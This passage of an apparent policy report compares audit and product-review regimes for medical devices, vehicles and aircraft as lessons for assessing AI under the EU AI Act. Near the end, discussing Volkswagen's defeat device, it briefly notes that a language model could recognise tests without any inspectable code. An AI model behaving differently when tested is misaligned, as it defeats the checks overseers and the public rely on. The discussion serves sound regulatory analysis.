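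In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American manufacturing facilities over 11 years. Facilities grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about their suppliers. This pattern fits the idea that certificates attract customers by reassuring them. Buyers of AI also usually know very little about how a provider works. If certificates reassure them in the same way, providers could gain sales from a certificate without improving their systems.

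Stronger evidence that outside checks can change what companies do comes from workplace inspections rather than quality audits. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-risk industries for inspection at random, so the results can't be explained by ambitious managers volunteering for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared inspected workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

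Those inspectors looked for actual hazards and could impose penalties, and the employers did not hire them. A quality auditor's work under Annex VII is more like theirs when she traces a training run from the computing logs to the live system, or tests the system herself, than when she reads a procedure and confirms that it exists. EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have compared the systems of providers that do and do not follow it. Such a comparison would have to test both groups' systems on the same data, because a provider that looks harder for errors may record more of them even if its system is no worse.

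## Medical devices: product files, quality audits and their record

Since the 1990s, EU law on medical devices has combined company audits with checks on product files. The law covers software as well as implants and scanners. The software from the section on procedures that checks chest scans for signs of cancer falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. The notified body always audits the company, but it reviews every product's file only in the higher risk classes.

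### Which files the notified body reads

The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The chest scan software would probably be in class IIb or III, because a patient could die if it missed a cancer.

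The usual route is set out in Article 52 and Annex IX. A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and returns at least once a year. It also examines technical documentation.

| Class | Files examined before the certificate | Files examined in later years |
|---|---|---|
| III | Every device | New devices, and changes that need approval |
| IIb, implantable | Every device, except simple ones such as screws and dental fillings | As for class III |
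| IIb, other | At least one from each generic device group | A sample |
| IIa | At least one from each category of devices | A sample |
| I | None for most devices | None for most devices |

A generic device group consists of devices with similar purposes and a common technology, while a category is usually broader. The rules for choosing the sample are in *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) by the MDCG, a group of national authorities whose guidance is not legally binding. Under this guidance, notified bodies should examine at least one file a year and, over the life of a certificate (five years at most), 15% of the devices in each category or group. According to *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*, a summary by the consultancy QbD Group, in December 2024 the MDCG revised a footnote in the 2019 text that allowed as little as 5% in the first cycle.

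If a company sells 40 class IIb programs, 20 in each of two generic device groups, the notified body reads two files before it issues the certificate and, at the 15% rate, six more over the next five years. The other 32 programs are sold with files that no one outside the company has examined. If a company sells only two programs, one in each group, the notified body reads both files before it issues the certificate.

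When choosing which devices to sample, the notified body must consider the novelty of the technology, the intended purpose and the results of earlier assessments, and it must record why it chose each device. The MDCG expects it to sample novel devices before familiar ones, so it should read the file of a new AI program before that of a conventional one in the same group. This is a sensible use of limited time, although a file chosen for its novelty may not be typical of the company's work.

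The assessor examines a sampled device as closely as a class III device, checking its file against all the Regulation's safety and performance requirements, but doesn't issue a separate certificate for it. The file is therefore per-system evidence about the sampled program, but only per-organisation evidence about the others in its group. If the assessor finds that the maker tested the sampled program on the wrong patients, the maker may have made the same mistake with the other 19.

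### Adding the AI Act's requirements

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, which represents member states on AI, published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how device law and the AI Act apply together. The guidance, which predates the July 2026 amendment, confirms that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law.

The medical file for the cancer software already contains a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the software works on patients. The AI Act also requires information such as where the training scans came from and whether a radiologist can override the software. The notified body can cover both laws in one audit, but it must also check that the company has procedures for managing training data, which a quality system written for devices without AI would not include.

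Sampling is harder to reconcile with the AI Act. Article 43(3) adds the Act's rules on examining an AI system's technical documentation to the device procedure but does not mention sampling. Read literally, it would require the notified body to examine the AI part of the file for each of the 40 programs, even if device law let the body skip the medical part for 32 of them. A notified body could argue instead that Article 43(3) requires makers to follow the device procedure, including sampling. The literal reading seems slightly stronger legally but much less practical, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company with many products.

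### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. It told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled them with a medical-grade gel from an approved supplier, but it filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women received PIP implants.

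TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and, after the EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, also examined the design file. The file described an implant with the approved gel, and the procedures described how PIP would make it. But TÜV Rheinland had no check that the implants leaving the factory matched the file.

According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. At the criminal trial in Marseille, the court heard that staff hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it before the auditors came. Inspectors from the French regulator found the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased.

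By contrast, an earlier inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found numerous breaches of manufacturing rules at PIP's factory. The FDA sent an inspector there in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and it then sent the company a warning letter. The letter concerned a different product and did not uncover the industrial gel, but it is evidence that PIP did not look well run to every competent visitor.

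A British expert review led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. It did not find that the gel was toxic. In 2013 the Marseille court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

PIP was insolvent, so women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

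The Court answered in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the notified body's role in the procedure is to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law to decide when a negligent notified body must pay damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim, since it saw no warning sign that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to investigate further.

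In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, but the country's highest civil court quashed the reversal in October 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The main question in these cases was whether the auditors should have noticed that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

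The check compares the amount of gel a factory bought with the amount its implants required. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 8 tonnes from the approved supplier, at least 22 tonnes came from somewhere else. Tidying up before the audit would not hide this gap. Forging the invoices could, but the supplier has copies to check them against. The auditor in the previous section who compared a company's computing logs with its training records used the same idea.

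### Rules introduced after PIP

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation later made unannounced audits compulsory but reduced the minimum frequency to once every five years. The notified body normally has to test a sample of the devices during these audits, so it can no longer rely only on the manufacturer's description of its products.

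The Regulation also requires checks closely matched to the PIP case. For class III devices, surveillance includes testing the parts or materials essential to the device's integrity. Where appropriate, the notified body must also check that the quantities of these parts or materials made or bought match the number of finished devices.

The equivalent check for software is less clear, because software uses up no raw material. An assessor could use a digital fingerprint of the code to compare the version running in a hospital with the version in the file, or run the hospital's copy on a set of scans to see whether it reproduces the results in the test report. Either check would catch a maker that sold something other than what it had documented. The assessor would still need to read the file, because a program could match it and be bad at finding cancer.

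### The proposal to examine fewer files

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax several of these rules. It responds to complaints that certification is slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that some makers have withdrawn useful devices rather than pay for it.

| Subject | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
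| Files for classes IIa and IIb before the certificate | At least one per category or generic device group | One representative device for a group, a category or the whole portfolio |
| Files for these classes in later years | At least one a year, and 15% over the certificate's life | Only where the notified body has a reason for concern |
| Surveillance audits | At least once a year | Every two years where justified by a lack of safety issues |
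| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | "For-cause" |
| Life of a certificate | Five years at most | No fixed limit, with periodic reviews |

For the company with 40 programs, the notified body would read one or two files at the start and might never read another. It would rely much more on evidence about the organisation, which it would also visit less often.

The rule on unannounced visits would again be close to the position in the 2017 judgment, which required a notified body to investigate only when it had evidence of a problem. As PIP showed, a company that hides its problems well gives its auditor no reason to visit unannounced. Surgeons' reports can provide that evidence, as they did in 2010, but only after the devices have been implanted in patients.

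The check on quantities would still apply to most class III devices. The exceptions are "well-established technology" devices, which must have a simple, stable design and no history of safety issues. Breast implants would probably not qualify, partly because of the PIP scandal.

The European Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It published no formal impact assessment, saying that the measures were targeted and had no viable alternatives. Of the 427 valid responses to its call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organisation. The evidence that the measures would cut costs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would keep patients just as safe.

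In the TÜV Association's *Sampling*, Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies, argue against the proposal because it would make systematic assessment of files impossible. They have an interest in selling more assessments, but they concede that current sampling is too burdensome for makers with few products, and they offer an alternative.

Under their plan, notified bodies would sample from broader groups of devices, cutting the number of groups from 2,027 to 930. They would examine at least 15% of a manufacturer's devices in the first three years, then between 5% and 15%, depending on the manufacturer's performance. A good record would reduce the number of file checks but never eliminate them. This is a more careful way of substituting one kind of evidence for the other, because the notified body would keep collecting results that could show its trust in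 the company was misplaced.

### Moving device law to Section B

The proposal would also move the device laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the July amendment did for machinery. The AI Act's requirements would then reach medical AI only through device law. Parliament tried to make this change sooner through its March 2026 amendments to the Digital Omnibus, which would have moved the Section A laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute. The device laws stayed in Section A because the Council wanted the AI Act and device law to keep applying in parallel, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, from the device industry's association.

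The Commission's text for devices is weaker than the one legislators adopted for machinery. The machinery text requires the Commission to write the AI requirements into the law by a deadline and ensure a consistent level of protection. For devices, a new Article 5(8) would only oblige the Commission to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements if it adopts certain detailed rules on high-risk AI, and would not oblige it to adopt any.

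The article also refers only to the AI Act's requirements for the AI system, in Chapter III, Section 2. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3, so the Commission would not have to carry it over. A notified body would still audit the manufacturer under device law's own quality system rules, but nothing in the article would require the auditors to ask how the manufacturer manages its training data.

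In another part of the proposal, the European Commission wants to adapt the classification rules so that certain devices, including software, fall into lower risk classes. If a program drops to class I and its maker no longer needs a notified body, its AI is no longer high-risk under the product route. A small change to a medical classification rule could thus remove both the outside assessment and the AI requirements it was meant to check.

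None of this is law yet. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Health ministers reached a political agreement on the Council's position on 8 December (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, and the device laws remain in Section A until they do.

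TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, responded to the ministers the same day. In its press release *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomes some progress but warns of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. This warning suggests that the Council kept at least part of the Commission's approach to AI.

### Reviewing each device in the United States

The FDA starts from the product. Before a company can sell most AI devices in the United States, it has to submit a file on that device, and the agency's own staff review it. There are three main routes:

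- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as its predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, later devices can use the new one as their predicate.
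- **Premarket approval** is for the highest-risk devices. The company has to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects its manufacturing.

The FDA does not usually inspect a company before granting a 510(k) clearance. It requires makers to have a quality management system and checks that system in later inspections. Since February 2026, its rules for these systems have been based on the international standard ISO 13485. For a medium-risk AI program, the FDA therefore reviews the product but may not visit the maker for some time, whereas an EU notified body audits the maker but may not read the product's file.

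A De Novo review can produce strong evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

Few AI devices reach the market with a study like that. The FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 in July 2025 and has grown since. About three quarters of them are for radiology, and nearly all came through the 510(k) route, where the company may only need to show that its device performs about as well as an older one, called the predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced chains of predicates and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied descended directly from a device without AI. Equivalence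 to such a device gives little information about errors that come from training data.

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial. The FDA may have seen data that the companies never published, so the study is firmer evidence about what doctors can find out than about what reviewers knew.

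Recalls give some idea of what happens after authorisation. Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

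That last finding fits the idea that reviewers should demand better product evidence, but it does not prove it. Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors to launch early might explain this. Large companies also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to act on complaints, so faults in their devices may be more likely to lead to recalls.

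### Pre-Cert: appraising the company instead

In 2017 the FDA began to test the opposite approach with its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert. The agency would appraise a software company and then review its individual products lightly or not at all. It doubted that a review designed for hardware suited software that its maker might update every few weeks. (US law now lets a company get certain future changes approved in advance, which a later section covers.)

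More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the agency picked nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from some of the world's largest companies to Tidepool, a small non-profit that makes diabetes software.

The FDA planned to appraise each company on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture". Companies would support their claims with their own processes and measurements, such as how fast they fixed reported faults, because the agency did not want to impose one set of procedures on both a phone maker and a pharmaceutical company. This flexibility also made two companies' results hard to compare.

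A company that passed would get one of two levels. At the lower level, it could sell certain low-risk software without review. At the higher level, for companies with a record in medical software, it could also sell some moderate-risk software without review. Riskier products would get a shorter review than usual. In return, companies would collect data on how their products performed in use and share this data with the FDA, which could then check whether its confidence in each company had been justified.

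In 2019 the FDA tested the method on software it had already reviewed in the normal way. Its staff asked whether a company appraisal plus a short product review would have given them enough information to decide. The agency also planned to run the new process alongside normal reviews of new products. Its published accounts of these tests were mostly qualitative, and it never precertified a company. As a result, no one can settle whether the method works by comparing the later faults of precertified companies' software with those of other companies' software.

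In October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority for the plan and how it would protect patients.

The legal problem was decisive. Under US law, the FDA authorises devices and cannot waive the evidence it requires for one on the grounds that it trusts the manufacturer. To stay within the law, the agency had to run the pilot through the De Novo route, which is open only to new types of device, so few products from the nine companies qualified. Any company can later use a De Novo device as a predicate, so an authorisation that rested partly on the first company's excellence would have been an odd benchmark for a competitor that nobody had appraised.

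The FDA concluded in its final report, in September 2022, that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would require legislation. This finding concerns American law, and the report does not settle whether a good appraisal of a company can predict the safety of its next product.

Another doubt about precertification is that a company can change owners or close while its software is still in use. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, one of the participants, in January 2021, and Pear Therapeutics, another participant, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. A precertification granted to either in 2019 would soon have applied to a company that had new owners or no longer existed.

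## Vehicles and aircraft: approving the maker and the product

Regulators of cars and aircraft approve both how a manufacturer works and each type of vehicle or aircraft it makes, whereas the FDA hoped that appraising a software company could replace most reviews of its products. Public authorities, not notified bodies, give the vehicle and aircraft approvals. Both sectors are in Section B, so the AI Act's requirements apply to them only through their own laws.

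### Cybersecurity certificates for carmakers

A carmaker needs type approval before selling a new model in the EU. A national approval authority, or a technical service that tests on its behalf, examines a vehicle of that type. Once the type is approved, the maker can sell any number of vehicles that match it.

UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for the EU, Japan and many other countries. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of a regulation that took effect in 2021, added an approval of the company. The regulation concerns cyberattacks, such as tampering with a car's over-the-air software updates.

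The carmaker first applies for a certificate for its cyber security management system. It must show that it has processes for identifying risks, testing vehicles, detecting attacks on cars already on the road and responding within a reasonable time. These processes must continue after production ends, until the last vehicle of the type is out of use. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time that the company still meets the requirements.

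The carmaker then submits the certificate with its application for approval of a vehicle type. The authority checks the documents to see whether the maker assessed this type's risks, including those from suppliers, and designed protections against them. It also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the most serious risks. The authority can still refuse approval to a certified maker, for example if the maker's risk assessment overlooked a threat listed in the regulation's annex.

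The authority tests the car only to verify that it contains the protections described in the documents. The maker must test whether those protections work. Still, the authority does compare the product with its file, which nobody did for PIP's breast implants.

The two approvals also depend on each other after the car goes on sale. If a company sells five types of car under one certificate and lets it expire, the authority must treat this as a modification of all five approvals and can withdraw any that no longer meet the conditions. A management failure can therefore stop sales of a car whose design has not changed. The maker must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work, and it can lose the certificate if its reports are inadequate.

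If a car type was first approved before July 2024 and its maker could not have developed it under a certified system, the maker may instead show that it gave cybersecurity adequate consideration. This exception also covers later extensions of the same approval, so some cars will stay on sale for years with weaker evidence about how their makers designed them.

### The new regulation on automated driving

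UNECE's forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the vote approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, but the rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object.

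CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That is unlikely, because more than half the members voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries outside this treaty, including the United States and China, which can decide whether to make it national law.

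The regulation covers systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, a manufacturer must provide four kinds of evidence to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

| Evidence | What the authority examines | Mainly about |
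|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The maker's processes, from development to monitoring on the road | The organisation |
| Safety case | The maker's claims about the system's safety, with arguments and evidence | The system |
| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and whether the scenarios cover foreseeable situations | The system |
| In-service reports | The system's performance after sale, including significant safety events | The system, and how the maker responds |

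In the forum's minutes, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the other three kinds of evidence. This choice is hard to avoid because fatal crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a system would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

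A track test can show that a car brakes for a dummy stepping out from behind a van, but not how often the car will kill someone. For that, the authority has to rely on the safety case before the car goes on sale and on reports from the road afterwards. As with the CV tool, the tests may miss a danger that the maker never thought of, such as a person lying in the road.

The benchmark of a careful human driver also leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. The guidance meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently was still a draft when the forum voted, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In a paper that autumn, the United Kingdom identified requirements in the regulation with no matching provision on how to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises this paper and several others in which governments propose changes or raise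 questions for the next version.

One of these papers, by European Commission researchers, uses records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether data from the road can give early warning of danger. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, both picked at random, you could correctly identify the crash from the distance to the vehicle ahead about 88% of the time. That is useful, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would probably be false.

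Japan is concerned about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. In a safety case for an older design, the manufacturer can argue separately that the car detects pedestrians and that it brakes for those it detects. These claims are harder to separate for an end-to-end model, and after an accident it may be impossible to establish which part went wrong.

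The Netherlands has proposed adding an AI management system to the safety and cybersecurity systems that carmakers already need. It would cover data, model development, testing and monitoring, and carmakers would not need AI-specific product tests or new approvals for model updates. The proposal resembles the FDA's Pre-Cert idea. It could be a useful addition to type approval, because a carmaker's existing procedures may not cover training data. But if it replaced testing of updated models, it would remove the link between company and product that makes Regulation No. 155 convincing.

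The United Kingdom has raised the related question of which company to audit. Many carmakers buy their driving software, so an audit of the carmaker may reveal little about how the AI model was made. Approving the driving system as a separate unit would let an authority audit its supplier once, rather than for every car that uses it. The British paper warns that responsibility could then become unclear, since the same software may behave differently in a van with other brakes and cameras.

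### Approving aircraft designers

Aviation regulation has combined approval of the maker with approval of the product for longer than vehicle regulation has. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each design from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and to get one it must normally hold a design organisation approval. For that approval, the company must show that it has competent engineers, that someone other than the author checks each demonstration of compliance, and that it monitors whether staff follow its procedures. The approval has no expiry date, but EASA keeps auditing the company.

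EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a new aircraft's design, rather than checking every calculation. It considers how novel and complex the part is, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed in that field. A good record can reduce the number of documents EASA reads, but the other factors concern the design, so a new feature that could cause a crash should get a close look whoever designed it. Of the laws described so far, the aviation rules are the most explicit about how far trust in a company may replace examination of its product.

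Machine learning makes the product harder to approve. Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by tracing its code back to written requirements, but a neural network that recognises runways has no line of code that defines what a runway looks like. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA suggested tracing the training data instead. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, time of day and kinds of runway. It then shows that the data cover those conditions, tests the trained model on separate data, and checks that the version installed in the aircraft performs as well as the one it trained.

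EASA turned this approach into a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It is meant to align aviation with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is generic, so EASA planned a second one to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

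The AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. In 2024 this duty covered rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026 the European Union extended it to areas such as aircrew training, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers by amending seven more articles of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law on aviation safety. The amendment changes little for an AI system built into an aircraft's design.

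The duty has no deadline and, like the one proposed for medical devices, does not cover the provider's quality management system. EASA already audits aircraft designers, though not necessarily on how they select training data. The recitals also preserve aviation's existing assessment procedures, so EASA will not have to hand this work to the AI Act's notified bodies.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

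The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they were unaware of it. The documents they had assessed described a much weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

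An international panel of aviation authorities had reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests simulated the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off several alarms at once, and the pilots had to work out which one mattered.

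Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. According to the September 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The report also cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

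Congress responded with a law in December 2020 that strengthened both kinds of evidence:

- **The product:** the FAA may not delegate its finding on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.
- **The organisation:** the FAA must approve each employee chosen to act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. Large manufacturers must have a safety management system.

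The law also required an expert review of safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The review of Boeing, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the staff on safety. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. No design review would have found this production fault.

Trust in Boeing was only part of the failure in the MAX case. A regulator that concentrates on new and critical features needs to know which features those are, and the FAA learned this mostly from Boeing. EASA's four factors have the same weakness. EASA relied largely on the FAA's work when it first accepted the MAX in Europe, but it carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly there again in 2021.

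The comparison with AI has limits. MCAS was software that followed fixed rules, and in both crashes it did what its designers had specified. An engineer who saw the full specification, with the single sensor and the stronger tail movement, could have predicted the danger. Engineers would seldom find a fault in a large neural network by reading its design. Aircraft also carry flight recorders, which helped investigators connect the two crashes quickly. If a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects thousands of people, there may be no single event that prompts an investigation.

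Delegation also differs from the AI Act's internal control, because Boeing's employees were acting for the FAA, which could take the work back.

### The Volkswagen diesel case

Regulators tested the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a fixed sequence of speeds. The engine software detected the test from signs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During the test it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

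Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within its limit, so faulty equipment did not explain the Jetta's result. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to certify its next models.

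The cars matched the type that the authorities had approved, so better factory audits would not have helped. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry found that no authority in the EU had looked for such software before the scandal broke, although the EU had banned it and researchers had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory.

The EU then changed how it approves and checks cars.

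| Change | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Emissions tests on public roads, for new types from September 2017 | Software could recognise the laboratory test |
| Makers must disclose how their software alters emission controls, and authorities can demand access to it | Authorities measured the exhaust without examining the software |
| Each country must test at least one vehicle on the market per 40,000 newly registered | Authorities rarely tested cars after approving them |
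| The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car | National authorities had little incentive to act against their own carmakers |

These changes were less strict than they look. In the first years, new types could emit 2.1 times the legal limit in the road test. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year has to test only 70, and these tests cover safety as well as emissions. Still, a maker can no longer pass just by building cars that detect one fixed test, and it cannot know which of its cars an authority will buy and measure.

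Apart from software inspection, the reforms mostly produce more evidence about the product. Volkswagen's settlement of the US criminal case also required an independent monitor inside the company for three years. An ordinary quality audit would probably not have exposed the scheme, since the engineers involved had reason to keep it out of the records.

Assessors of AI systems can copy the main remedy, which is to make tests realistic and unpredictable, but emissions are unusually easy to measure. The law sets a limit in milligrams per kilometre, and anyone can rent a car and attach an instrument to it. Fairness in a CV-screening tool has no agreed unit of measurement, and the provider may control access to the tool.

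The search for hidden software is also harder to apply to AI systems. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues extracted the program from a Volkswagen engine controller and found code that Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written to compare the car's progress with the official test cycle. A language model that recognises tests has no comparable passage in its parameters for an inspector to read.

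## Changes to an AI system after it has been assessed

Volkswagen's diesel cars mostly kept their original engine software, so testing a used car still provided evidence about the type that the authorities had approved. But an AI provider may release a new version every month. If the stadium system's provider does this, a year after certification the cameras will be running a model that the notified body has never examined.

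Retraining is harder to check than most software updates. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually work out which functions depend on it. Retraining can alter every parameter of a model, so an improvement in one place may come with new errors elsewhere. Suppose that, in a test on the same 5,000 people, version 1 misses 50 and version 2 misses 40. Version 2 may have recognised 35 of the people version 1 missed, but missed 25 whom version 1 recognised. If most of those 25 are older women, version 2 may be worse at recognising older women even though it misses fewer people overall.

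Repeating the whole assessment for every version would be slow and expensive, and might lead providers to postpone fixes. The AI Act therefore requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then counts as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment.

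Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they are placed on the market, which its recitals describe as adapting automatically. It is therefore unclear whether the exception covers a model that engineers retrain every month. This may not matter much, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes. But the definition sets no standard for how precise the plan must be, and a careless provider could claim to have foreseen almost anything.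 The sensible reading is that a plan counts only if the assessor could check it.

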